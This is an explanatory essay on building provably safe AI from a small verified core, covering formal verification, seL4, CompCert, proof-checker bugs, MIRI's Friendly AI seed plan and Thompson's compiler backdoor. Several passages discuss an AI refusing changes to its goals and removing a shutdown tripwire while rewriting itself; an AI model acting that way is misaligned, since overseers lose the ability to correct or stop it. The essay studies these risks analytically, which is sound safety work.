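# Provably safe AI from a small verified core: the case for simplicity and the obstacles to it

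## What does it mean to prove a program safe?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets a stated requirement on every input the proof covers. NASA has used it for critical flight software, and Google and Firefox have put verified components into their web browsers, according to Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine. Some researchers have hoped to make advanced artificial intelligence safe in the same way. They would write a small program, prove that it behaves as intended, and let it grow into a capable AI only through changes that keep the proof intact. Whether this could work depends on what a proof about a program establishes.

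A verification has three parts. The program is code much like what a programmer would write without a proof in mind. The specification states precisely what the program must or must not do, along with assumptions about its surroundings. The proof is the argument that the program meets the specification. A separate program, the proof checker, compares each step of the finished proof with fixed rules and accepts or rejects the proof.

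A specification for a program that sorts numbers might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program could meet that requirement by ignoring its input and printing 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A proof checker cannot supply the missing requirement. The manual for Lean, a widely used language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs, warns that the software can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended. The right requirements are much harder to find for the behaviour of an AI system.

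Safety specifications usually take a standard form. In *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks*, Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues (2024) call a program P safe when a postcondition holds after every possible run that starts with a precondition true. This is written pre → [P] post, where [P] means "after every run of P". When a program controls a machine, P is often a loop in which the controller acts and then the physical world changes for a moment, repeated any number of times.

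### A tank that cannot overflow

Suppose a program controls a pump that adds water to a 100-litre tank. At each step, the program reads a level sensor and runs the pump only if the reading is 95 litres or less. The pump adds at most 5 litres per step. Water may drain out, but it can enter only through the pump. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100 litres.

L is the true level and R is the sensor's reading. The proof that L ≤ 100 uses induction, which means showing that the claim holds at the start and that no single step can break it.

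- At the start, the tank holds 100 litres or less. This is the precondition.
- If the pump runs during a step, then R ≤ 95. The sensor is accurate, so L = R and therefore L ≤ 95. The pump adds at most 5, so the new level is at most 95 + 5 = 100.
- If the pump stays off, no water enters. The level was at most 100 before the step and it is at most 100 after it.

The pump is either on or off, so there are no other cases. The level is at most 100 after the first step, therefore after the second, and so on for as long as the program runs.

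If the sensor reads 3 litres low, then R = L − 3, and the reading is 95 when the true level is 98. The program runs the pump as designed, and the level reaches 103. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes that L = R, which is false in this tank.

An engineer who knows about the error can prove something weaker and more useful by assuming only that the reading is never more than 3 litres off and lowering the threshold from 95 to 92. When the pump runs, R ≤ 92, so L ≤ 95, and the new level is again at most 100. This wastes some capacity, because if the sensor reads 3 litres high, the pump stops once the tank holds more than 89 litres. The new proof still depends on a claim about a physical sensor.

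Xiang and colleagues include this kind of error in their models. They use separate variables for the physical quantity and its reading, set the two equal for a working sensor, and let the reading vary within a fixed range for a sensor under attack. One of their examples is also a water tank, but it starts with 50 pounds of dissolved salt and must always hold at least 20. The requirement still holds when readings are off by up to 3 pounds, because the incoming water carries enough salt to keep the amount above 25 pounds. They measure this slack as the shortest distance between the states a system can reach and the unsafe ones. For the overflow tank with its original threshold, that distance is zero because the level can reach exactly 100, so even a slightly low reading can cause a spill.

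Real gauges can fail more badly than this. At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, a 6-million-litre tank was filling with petrol at the Buncefield depot in England when its gauge stopped registering the rise. According to *Buncefield*, the accident report by Britain's Competent Authority, the gauge's three alarms could not sound because the displayed level stayed below all of them. A separate switch should have shut off the flow, but nobody had fitted the padlock that kept its lever in the working position. Petrol began to spill at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded. A frozen gauge's error grows for as long as the tank fills, so a proof that allowed for 3 litres of error, or 3,000, would not have covered this failure.

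### Proof and testing

A test runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the result. Testing therefore examines a finite set of runs, as IEEE's *Formal verification* puts it, while a proof covers every behaviour the model allows.

Suppose the programmer had typed 96 instead of 95. A tester with an accurate sensor fills the tank to every multiple of 5 litres in turn and lets the program act once each time. The tester finds no fault, because the pump brings the level from 95 to exactly 100 and stays off at 100. The fault appears only when the level is above 95 and no higher than 96. Anyone attempting the proof would find it immediately, because the pump can now raise the level to 96 + 5 = 101, so the case with the pump running can't be proved.

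For AI, the difference matters most when we need to know whether a danger is absent. In their manifesto *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that evaluations that look for problems can find them but can never show that there are none.

In 2026, AI agents applied both methods to one piece of software. Ten agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for every input smaller than one gigabyte. The number of such inputs has more than two and a half billion digits. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another agent attacked a copy of the library with the theorems removed and found no memory errors in the library's own code in about 106 million test runs.

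It did find two bugs, both outside the proof. One was in the part of the library that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file that listed several exabytes of contents made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. A size calculation there could wrap around to a small number, so the program reserved about 23 bytes and then read far more data into them.

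The runtime bug is a reason to keep testing software that has a proof. Tests run on the actual machine, with its sensor and compiler, so they can catch a false assumption that the proof depends on. Filling the real tank to 98 litres and switching the program on would have exposed the faulty sensor in one step.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a safety proof to show that the real system is safe. For the tank, it includes the sensor, the pump's rating of 5 litres, the absence of any other inflow, the computer that runs the program, the specification and the proof checker.

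*What the Proofs Assume* is such an inventory for seL4, a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system, which controls access to memory and devices). The proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as the model predicts, and that any devices that write directly to memory are well behaved. It also used to assume that the compiler was correct, but on some processors seL4's developers have removed that assumption by verifying the compiler's output. They regard the inventory as a benefit of verification, since a reviewer can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. They also accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to check those by other means.

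A proof that a program is correct can rest on a false assumption about arithmetic. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that a textbook version was broken, even though the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved it correct and then tested it. The program finds the middle of the range by adding two positions and halving the sum. This method is correct for mathematical integers, which have no maximum, but *A Survey of Binary Search* explains that in a very large list the sum can exceed the largest integer the machine can store.

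The proof checker is the part of the trusted base that designers can most easily keep small, because it only has to go through a proof line by line, not search an enormous space of possible arguments to find one. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that takes 300 lines of Python. Lean has a similar design, which Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe in *Lean* as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Such a kernel checks a proof the same way whether it came from a careful mathematician or an untrusted AI.

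Small checkers can still have bugs. The July 2026 release notes for Lean (2026) report a kernel flaw that a malicious program could use to get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. An independently written checker did not have this flaw, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the flaw, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in the second checker. Lean's developers fixed the kernel and promised more independent checkers.

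Convenient features can also enlarge the trusted base without the user noticing. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which is faster than doing the calculation in the kernel but requires trusting the compiler as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company found a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. When the input specified one byte at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled code gave the whole original text. Together the two results imply that an empty text is not empty, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's command for listing a theorem's assumptions did show that the proof depended on compiled code.

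### The proposal, and what in it might be simple

The proposal for AI applies the induction used for the tank to successive versions of a program. The AI system starts from a core, a small program that people design by hand and prove safe. The core may then rewrite itself or build a successor, but only if a checker accepts a proof that the new version is also safe and will apply the same rule to its own successors. If every change passes, every later version is safe, however large it becomes. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that worked on this problem early, says that an AI might be allowed occasional errors in recognising objects, but that its core decision-making needs strong guarantees, including the module that approves the AI's changes to itself. Because the assumptions behind a proof are uncertain, MIRI called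 formal proofs "especially strong probabilistic evidence" and did not expect certainty from them.

Four things in this scheme might be simple, and people who argue over whether safe AI must be simple do not always mean the same one.

- The starting program is the core before it has learned or changed anything. The tank's controller, which compares one number with 95, is about as simple as a program can be.
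- The finished system is whatever the core has become by the time people rely on it. It might contain billions of learned weights, the numbers that training sets inside a neural network and that determine most of its behaviour.
- The specification may be short even when the program is long. The lean-zip theorem takes a few lines, although a reader must also understand the definitions it uses. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They do not say the same of "Don't harm humans".
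- The proof checker need not grow with the proofs it checks. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, by Trail of Bits' count, and a longer proof would need more computing time but no new rules.

A small core can grow into a system that no person could read, and a checker of a few hundred lines can verify a proof about either the core or the full system. If intelligence requires a large body of knowledge, the finished system must be large, but that does not mean the core, the specification or the checker must be.

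## Who proposed building AI from a small verified core, and how was it meant to work?

The best-known version of the plan came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (renamed MIRI in 2013) in 2000. He wanted a small team to write a seed AI, an AI that starts small and improves its own design. Its goals would stay fixed while everything else about it changed. He called the intended result Friendly AI. Other researchers shared the aim but had different ideas about which parts should stay fixed.

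### From a seed to a proof

The earliest documents emphasized speed more than proof. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, an early strategy document, Yudkowsky reduced the technical work to three stages of a seed AI that a private research team would design. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, he expected in 2000 that the institute would need five to twenty years, probably eight to ten.

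In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any safety method that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a method would stop working as the AI improved. He also assumed that nobody could restrain an advanced AI by force, so its safety had to come from its goals.

He began by imagining perfect software, twenty lines of code that its designers know to be reliable for reasons they can explain to people who don't program. Friendly behaviour seemed to need more than twenty lines, since the right action depends on the facts of each situation. He answered that an AI should not need explicit instructions for every case. For example, an AI that directs traffic needs the aim of preventing accidents, and can find out for itself whether driving on the left or the right prevents more of them. This opening discussion does not call for a mathematical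 proof.

Yudkowsky also did not expect the finished mind to be simple. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he described intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of specialised, interdependent processes.

Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that late in 2002 he concluded his earlier proposals would have ended in disaster if anyone had carried them out. He rejected the careful arguments he had built for going ahead without full knowledge, and decided that he should not proceed until he knew it was safe.

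Yudkowsky (2004) gave the plan a more mathematical form in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He wanted the AI to maintain an "abstract invariant", a precisely stated property of its goals that would stay the same however it rewrote itself. He considered this "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint" and thought the hard part was finding an invariant that would not lead to human extinction. An AI that learned to value human smiles, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. His list of ways to wipe out humanity therefore included building an AI that improves itself by near-certain deduction and keeps its invariant perfectly, without understanding how to choose the right invariant.

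### What the proof was to cover

Yudkowsky's clearest statement of what he hoped to prove is in a blog comment. In March 2010 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who worked with the institute, discussed "provably Friendly AI" in *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks.) Yudkowsky commented that Goertzel was arguing against "a bit of a strawman". Goertzel then rewrote the post and copied the comment into it verbatim.

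In his comment, Yudkowsky said the aim was to prove that the AI will try to maximise a particular goal function, given its beliefs, and will "preserve this entire property (including this clause) as it self-modifies". The proof would cover only what happens inside the computer, and so only the AI's thinking, not "a physically good outcome".

The words in brackets are essential. Let G be the goal function, and call a program faithful to G if it meets two conditions:

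- It chooses whatever action best serves G according to its own beliefs.
- It replaces itself only with a program that is also faithful to G.

The second condition is needed because, under the first alone, the AI could build a successor that pursues G but is free to build a third program that does not. When both conditions hold, a proof that the core is faithful covers all of its successors, by the same induction as for the water tank.

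The phrase "given its beliefs" means that the proof doesn't cover whether those beliefs are true. Suppose G is a patient's recovery, and the AI wrongly believes that a certain drug will help. It gives the drug and the patient dies, even though the AI was faithful to G throughout and the proof was correct.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, explained why they would verify an AI's goals rather than its success in the outside world. A computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic, unlike the outside world. Nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones. An AI can recover from a failed tactic by correcting its beliefs and trying again. But it might have to make a million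 changes to itself in a row, and it may not recover from one that corrupts its goals.

Proponents expected the AI to help keep its goals unchanged. Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, and most AIs would likewise refuse a change to their goals, provided they could predict its effect. A proof would let them make that prediction. Chip makers already proved chips correct by having engineers guide the proof while software checked each step, because neither could do the job alone. A capable AI might both guide and check the proofs for its own code.

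In a reply to *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, by Fox and Sotala (2013), Yudkowsky calculated how reliable each change to an AI would have to be to preserve its goals. If each change has an independent probability p of corrupting the goals, the chance that they survive n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, the goals have a 37% chance of surviving a million changes and practically no chance of surviving a billion. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion, p would have to be about one in a hundred billion, which no realistic amount of testing could confirm.

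A proof replaces the separate risk of each change with assumptions shared by all of them. If the trusted base is sound, it is sound for every change. But if the checker has a flaw that only unusual proofs can trigger, like the one in Lean's kernel, each change would again carry some risk.

The calculation also assumes that nothing repairs the damage. People or the AI itself might notice a small drift in the AI's goals and reverse it, although an AI whose goals had changed would have less reason to change them back.

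### Goertzel's criticisms and other seed designs

Goertzel valued a proof about the AI's thinking mainly as a step towards a proof about its effects, which he expected to be harder. As an extreme case, he imagined aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1,000. Even an AI with perfect goals would then get its makers killed. Any proof about physical effects would also depend on current science, and scientists in the 1800s could have proved from the physics of their time that nuclear weapons were impossible. Yudkowsky had never promised a proof about effects, so this doesn't refute his plan, but people relying on the AI would still need other reasons to think its good intentions would lead to good results.

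Later that year, Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, rejected the case for requiring a proof at all. As he understood it, the institute believed that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve itself to a superhuman level very quickly, and then probably harm people because most possible minds do not share human values. He agreed that the conclusion followed from the premises but did not accept the premises.

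He also had his own idea for keeping an AI's goals stable. In 2002 Goertzel had suggested that some ways of organising values would survive repeated self-modification better than others, and that programmers could instil them through a mixture of code and teaching. In 2010 he proposed GOLEM, a design in which a few parts stay fixed while the AI rewrites the rest. Goertzel (2010), in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent*, and in an earlier post, described how it would work:

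- A Goal Evaluator, outside the AI, scores possible futures.
- A Predictor estimates how likely each future is if the AI runs a given program.
- A Searcher looks for better programs.
- A fixed Metaprogram installs the program with the highest expected score. It also installs better Searchers and Predictors when it finds them.
- A hard-wired Tester judges each new Predictor by how well it would have predicted events in the AI's records.

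The expected score of a program P is the sum of Pr(W | P) × G(W) over all possible futures W. The Predictor supplies Pr(W | P), and the Goal Evaluator supplies G(W). The goal includes keeping this arrangement in place.

Goertzel called an AI "steadfast" if it continues to pursue the same goals over a long period. He conjectured that GOLEM would keep its architecture while pursuing its goal, as long as the Goal Evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware. He started a proof but did not publish one, and he described the theorems he had sketched as "pretty weak".

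If the conjecture is right, an AI could make a billion changes without any of them reaching the part that scores its goals. Most of the difficulty then lies in the Goal Evaluator, which has to judge every future a superhuman AI might bring about. Goertzel first thought that a narrow AI could do this. After questions from the researcher Abram Demski, he let the Searcher learn faster approximations of the evaluator, which puts learned programs between the fixed goal and the AI's decisions. The Tester is also limited, because a Predictor can match the past perfectly and still fail in conditions the AI has never met. Goertzel suspected that preserving goals was the easier problem, and that the really hard one was updating them for a changing world without losing their original spirit.

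Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues built what they called a bounded seed system. It starts from a small amount of hand-written code and grows by experience, within limits that its designers set. Their prototype learned to hold a spoken interview by watching people do it. This is evidence that a small seed can acquire a complicated skill, but the researchers offered no proof that its goals would stay the same through unlimited changes.

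### The race with less careful teams

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to the plan in a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on doing the safety work beforehand would probably not be the first to build one. Fox and Sotala agreed that teams willing to use imperfect rules of thumb would have a decisive lead. People at the institute had told them that safety research would instead help the institute build an intelligent system sooner, because it would force them to find the right basic design.

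Yudkowsky replied to the race argument that he was "not being graded on a curve", meaning that even the most careful of several competing teams could make a fatal mistake. Another commenter told Legg that there was no point in finishing sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome. These are strong reasons for a team not to skip its own safety work, but a less careful team could still finish first. Legg was right about the order of events. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, and nobody has proved that their goals would survive self-modification.

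Fox and Sotala wanted the institute to work on imperfect safety measures as well. They compared a 10% chance of achieving perfect safety with a 40% chance of achieving a method that provides only 40% safety, which works out to 10% for the first strategy and 16% for the second. Yudkowsky answered that a method with a supposed 40% chance of working would really have almost none, because its errors would build up over many changes. He thought only someone aiming for a higher standard would examine the problem closely enough to notice this.

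Both sides were guessing at the numbers, and the comparison depends on how often an AI would make changes that could corrupt its goals. If it makes a billion such changes with no chance of repair, Yudkowsky's estimate is better. If the changes are rare and people can inspect the system after each one, an imperfect method could work. Fox and Sotala accepted that attempting a proof, even with little chance of success, might be right if the first AGIs were certain to improve themselves explosively, but they did not think anyone knew this.

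Yudkowsky saw some value in backup measures, such as a tripwire that shuts down the AI when it starts looking for ways to deceive its programmers. He thought a tripwire could reveal a bad design early enough for people to abandon it, but he did not trust it to make a bad design safe. This was partly because the AI could remove the tripwire when rewriting its own code, unless its goals gave it a reason to accept being shut down. Finding such goals was an open problem.

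### Experiments, errors and real code

Legg also doubted that anyone could solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design to study, because a purely theoretical team would probably miss something important. Goertzel similarly wanted to combine mathematics with experiments on prototypes.

In a 2013 discussion, whose transcript MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky explained why he put limited trust in experiments. He was happy to rely on the next random draw from a barrel if a thousand draws from it had gone well, but he said a superintelligent AI would be in conditions that none of the earlier tests had sampled. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, said that they would still test some parts, prove properties of others and add spare hardware, as engineers do for a Mars probe. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, replied that a Mars probe benefits from a very restricted environment.

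Yudkowsky's point shows that tests of a weak AI can't establish the safety of a much stronger one, but not that a team can do without tests, which exposed the lean-zip bugs. The plan's history also gives Legg some support. Ten years after Yudkowsky described preserving goals as relatively straightforward, MIRI (2014) still called designing stably self-improving AIs with desirable goals "the core challenge". However, one of the main obstacles, Löb's theorem, came from mathematical logic, and no prototype was needed to reveal it.

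Even a correct theory might not describe the program that people eventually run. Fox and Sotala compared Yudkowsky's future theory with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that researchers had turned only into toy systems. A practical AI would need shortcuts that the theory did not include, so a proof about the theory would not apply to the AI. One reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* had already suggested the natural solution of proving things about the code itself. Without such a proof, an arithmetic error like the one in binary search could change the value an AI places on cheesecake from a thousandth to 10⁵⁰. seL4's developers completed this kind of proof for a small kernel whose requirements they could state.

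Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work on cryptography, worried more about errors in the proof or in its definition of safety. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, borrowed this argument in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute built its AI and switched it on.

Machine checking helps with the first kind of error but not the second. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, points to cryptographic systems that were widely used and had published security proofs, but were later broken because the proofs relied on a false assumption, for example about what an attacker could do. Experts had years to examine those proofs in public, and a small team working quickly and in secret would have had less outside review. A commenter answered that careful experts can know a system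 is secure against a stated class of attacks. That is true, but a safe superintelligence would also need to withstand problems that nobody had thought to state.

### How MIRI's plan changed

In early 2013 MIRI changed its mission statement to say it would build a smarter-than-human AI itself only "as necessary". Muehlhauser explained in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that the wording was a compromise, because he was less sure than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try to build one. In the discussion later that year, Yudkowsky said that the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but whoever did it would have to design for safety from the beginning.

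The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* still called for a mathematical basis for trusting AI. It said that researchers needed a "solid formal understanding" of why they could trust a system, and that it was not enough for the system to seem to work. It also treated mistakes in early AI systems as inevitable, and asked how to make an AI that would help its programmers correct them.

Wei Dai says MIRI gave up the original plan mainly because alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals, turned out to be so difficult. He thinks it was a bad plan even given what people knew in 2013, partly because success would have given a small group enormous power. Others who followed or worked with MIRI disagree about how firmly it ever intended to build such an AI itself. One recalls that around 2016, though he is unsure of the date, the plan changed from an AI that would act on humanity's behalf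 in general to a more limited one that would stabilise the world while people solved the full problem. Another says MIRI now aims for an international ban on advanced AI.

The plan could in principle include neural networks. In the 2013 discussion, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that Google had trained. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" with that if the learning method was well understood and the network only supplied information. The parts that chose actions or changed the AI's code needed much more rigour, as in MIRI's safety groundwork.

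Yudkowsky accepted having a trained network inside a system that people understand. Today's leading AI systems mostly reverse this arrangement, with learned weights choosing the actions and writing the code while ordinary software around them passes messages and runs tools. Yudkowsky thought that people might take useful pieces out of an AI like this and put them into a Friendly one, but he doubted that anyone could fit a Friendly design onto the whole system afterwards. Some researchers now hope to avoid that problem by having language models write an AI in plain code.

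## Why would the core have to be simple?

Proponents wanted a small core mainly because they had to prove something about it. A proof must cover everything a program might do, and the number of possible behaviors grows much faster than the program itself.

Suppose a program makes 40 independent yes-or-no decisions. Each decision doubles the number of possible paths, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Testing them all at a thousand paths a second would take about 35 years. With 20 more decisions, it would take more than 36 million years.

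A proof can cover many paths at once. Suppose each of 40 decisions adds either 1 or 2 to a running total that starts at 0, and the specification is that the total never exceeds 80. If the total is at most 2k after k decisions, it is at most 2(k + 1) after the next, because each decision adds at most 2. So after 40 decisions it is at most 80. The proof takes 80 short checks, one for each outcome of each decision. A claim that every step preserves, such as "the total is at most 2k", is called an invariant. The earlier claim that the tank never held more than 100 litres was also an invariant.

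Suppose instead that each decision adds one of two six-digit numbers, and the total must not end at exactly 20,000,000. The program isn't any longer than before, but an upper limit on the total doesn't help, because the last addition may be safe after some earlier choices and unsafe after others. The proof is easy if the designer used only multiples of 7, since 20,000,000 is not one. If the numbers have no such pattern, someone has to track all the totals that the earlier decisions could have produced.

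A proof can succeed where testing fails, but only if the design lets people reason about one part at a time. Even then, writing the proof may take far more work than writing the program.

### What proofs have cost

The best-documented example is seL4, a verified microkernel. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Their proof ran to 200,000 lines in Isabelle, a proof assistant (software for writing machine-checked proofs). Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that the proof would fill 3,500 printed pages. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

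Much of this effort went into invariants. The proof has more than 150, including the rule that only the idle thread, which runs when the computer has nothing else to do, is ever in the idle state. A stray write anywhere in the kernel could break this rule, so checking only the code that handles the idle thread isn't enough, and the proof has to show that every operation preserves every invariant.

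A kernel with 150 invariants and 100 operations would have 15,000 combinations to check. Doubling both numbers would raise that to 60,000. But if the larger kernel consisted of two halves that could not touch each other's data, each half would need only 15,000 checks, for a total of 30,000. Many of the checks would be trivial, but a person or a program would still have to do them.

Klein and colleagues designed seL4 to keep its parts from interfering with each other. They moved device drivers out of the kernel and let other programs decide how to divide up memory. They also kept interrupts mostly switched off while the kernel was running. If another activity can interrupt the kernel between steps A and B, A must leave the system in a state where any activity that might run can work correctly, and each of those activities must leave it in a state where B can. The kernel therefore checks for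 waiting interrupts only at a few chosen points.

These restrictions did not make seL4 slow. Its fastest route for passing a message between programs took 224 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable kernel with hand-written assembly code, although the proof did not yet cover that route. In the 1970s, a UCLA team simplified a kernel to make it verifiable, but the result was about ten times slower, and the team finished a fifth of its proofs in five person-years.

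The work required for later changes to seL4 depended more on how they affected the rest of the kernel than on their size. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Adding single-use permissions for replying to a message involved less than 5% of the code, but it broke several invariants about how permissions behave. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

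Klein and colleagues did not consider the total effort unreasonable. They expected a similar kernel to take 8 person-years with the tools they had by then, including 6 for the proof. This total is twice what a standard estimation model predicted for writing seL4 without any proof. They also found 144 defects in the C code during the proof, after 16 had been found through student projects and work on a version for another processor.

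At 6 person-years for 8,700 lines, a program of a million lines would need about 690 person-years of proof, even if the work grew only in proportion to the code. It could easily grow faster if the parts depended on each other. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the addition of security proofs and a proof about the compiled code. By then the proofs and specifications had reached 480,000 lines, while the kernel was still about 10,000.

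CompCert, a verified compiler for the C programming language, took less work. A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into the machine code that a processor runs. CompCert's specification is that the translated program behaves as the original would. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports about 3 person-years of work and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. The compiler made up 14% of those lines and its correctness proof 76%, so each line of compiler needed more than five lines of proof on average.

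CompCert is easier to divide than a kernel. It translates a program in 14 small passes, and if each pass preserves the program's behaviour, so does the whole sequence. Leroy could therefore prove each pass correct separately, usually in 1,500 to 3,000 lines. He used eight intermediate languages, more than a compiler of this kind would normally have, because proofs about many slightly different languages were easier than proofs about a few general ones.

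He also left one of the cleverest parts unproved. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage locations, and the compiler must decide which values will share them. Two values needed at the same time can't share a register. Finding a good arrangement is hard, but checking one for clashes is easy. In CompCert, unverified code proposes an arrangement and a small verified program checks it. If the check fails, compilation stops.

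Code compiled by CompCert ran on average 12% slower than code compiled by GCC, a widely used compiler, at its second optimisation level. Researchers who tested compilers with randomly generated programs spent about six years of processor time on CompCert's development version without finding any mistranslations, according to a passage that seL4's developers quote. Every other compiler they tested had such errors. The project kept growing, to 50,000 lines and 4 person-years of work according to *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011), and CompCert now compiles nearly all of C for four processor families.

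The effort needed for verification also depends on what people want to prove. *Formally verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2016) charts verification tools, from those that prove basic safety properties of programs with about a million lines to those that prove the full correctness of far smaller programs. An automatic tool might prove that a variable always stays within a range without proving that the program computes the right answer. A large core could therefore be practical to verify if its specification covered only basic properties, but proving that it will preserve an AI's goals requires a much stronger specification.

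### Why proof checkers stay tiny

Proof systems separate finding from checking in the same way as CompCert's register allocator. The checking itself can work in more than one way.

In Metamath, a proof is a list of steps, and each step cites an axiom or an earlier theorem. The checker replaces the variables in that statement with expressions and confirms that the statement's hypotheses have already been proved or assumed. For example, it can get "7 + 0 = 7" from "x + 0 = x" by replacing x with 7. Because checking a proof consists almost entirely of substitution, a checker in Python needs only 300 to 350 lines. It can check about 40,000 theorems in a few seconds.

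The HOL family of proof assistants, which includes the version of Isabelle that seL4's developers used, protects its theorems differently. Only the kernel can create an object that the system treats as a theorem. In HOL Light, the kernel has ten rules of inference and takes about 400 lines. Users can add search programs of any size, but these must use the kernel for each logical step. A bug in a search program can stop it from finding a proof but can't turn a false statement into a theorem. The makers of HOL Zero, another member of the family, offered $100 to anyone who found a flaw in its logic.

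A small checker can also protect people from code they did not write. In proof-carrying code, a supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the receiver's safety rules, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program. Felty (2002), in *An Introduction to Proof-Carrying Code*, considered what happens if the program or proof is damaged in transit. A damaged proof will probably fail the check, and if it passes, it is another valid proof. If a damaged program passes, it is still safe, though it may no longer do what its author intended. The receiver has to trust the checker and the rules, but not the supplier's compiler or the software that found the proof.

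Because a checker is small, people can write several of them. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that filled 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independently written checker accepted it in less than 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several others, written in different programming languages, also accepted it. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's main library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved this statement. The communities certified the proof the day after its release.

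The practical reason for this caution was that AI models had become very good at finding bugs. During 2026 they helped expose a series of them in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes two responses. Lean's community now maintains a collection of 36 checkers, and Breitner wrote one with a formal proof of its correctness. A mistake that gets past one checker is less likely to get past many, although Ramana Kumar showed, by combining two unrelated bugs, that a single proof can sometimes defeat two checkers.

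### How a clean program can contain a hidden attack

A small core would let people read all of its source code, but reading it would not be enough. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, demonstrated an attack in which the source code of every program involved looks harmless, but the machine code contains a secret way in.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) points out that a program can print an exact copy of its own source code, along with any amount of extra code. It also shows that a compiler can contain information that its source code no longer contains. The C compiler is written in C, so each version compiles the next. If a programmer wants "\v" to stand for a vertical tab, which has the character code 11, the number 11 has to appear in the compiler's source once. After that, the source can define "\v" as "\v", because the existing compiler supplies the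 number when it translates that line.

An attacker can hide a password in the same way:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this change. The attacker therefore adds another, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it translates a compiler.
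3. The attacker translates the altered source with the normal compiler and installs the result.
4. The attacker restores the compiler's original source.

The login program's source was never altered, and the compiler's source is clean again. But if a suspicious user rebuilds the compiler from that clean source, the installed compiler puts both changes back. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who run untrusted code. Attackers later spread malicious code through the programming tools Delphi (2009) and Xcode (2015), as the blog post *Ken Thompson* (2016) notes.

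In the same way, a proof about an AI's core could be correct for the source code while the computer ran something else. An infected compiler could also alter the proof checker so that it accepted any proof containing a certain phrase. Even the 350-line Metamath checker depends on much larger software to run its Python code, so a reviewer who reads all 350 lines has read only a small part of the trusted base.

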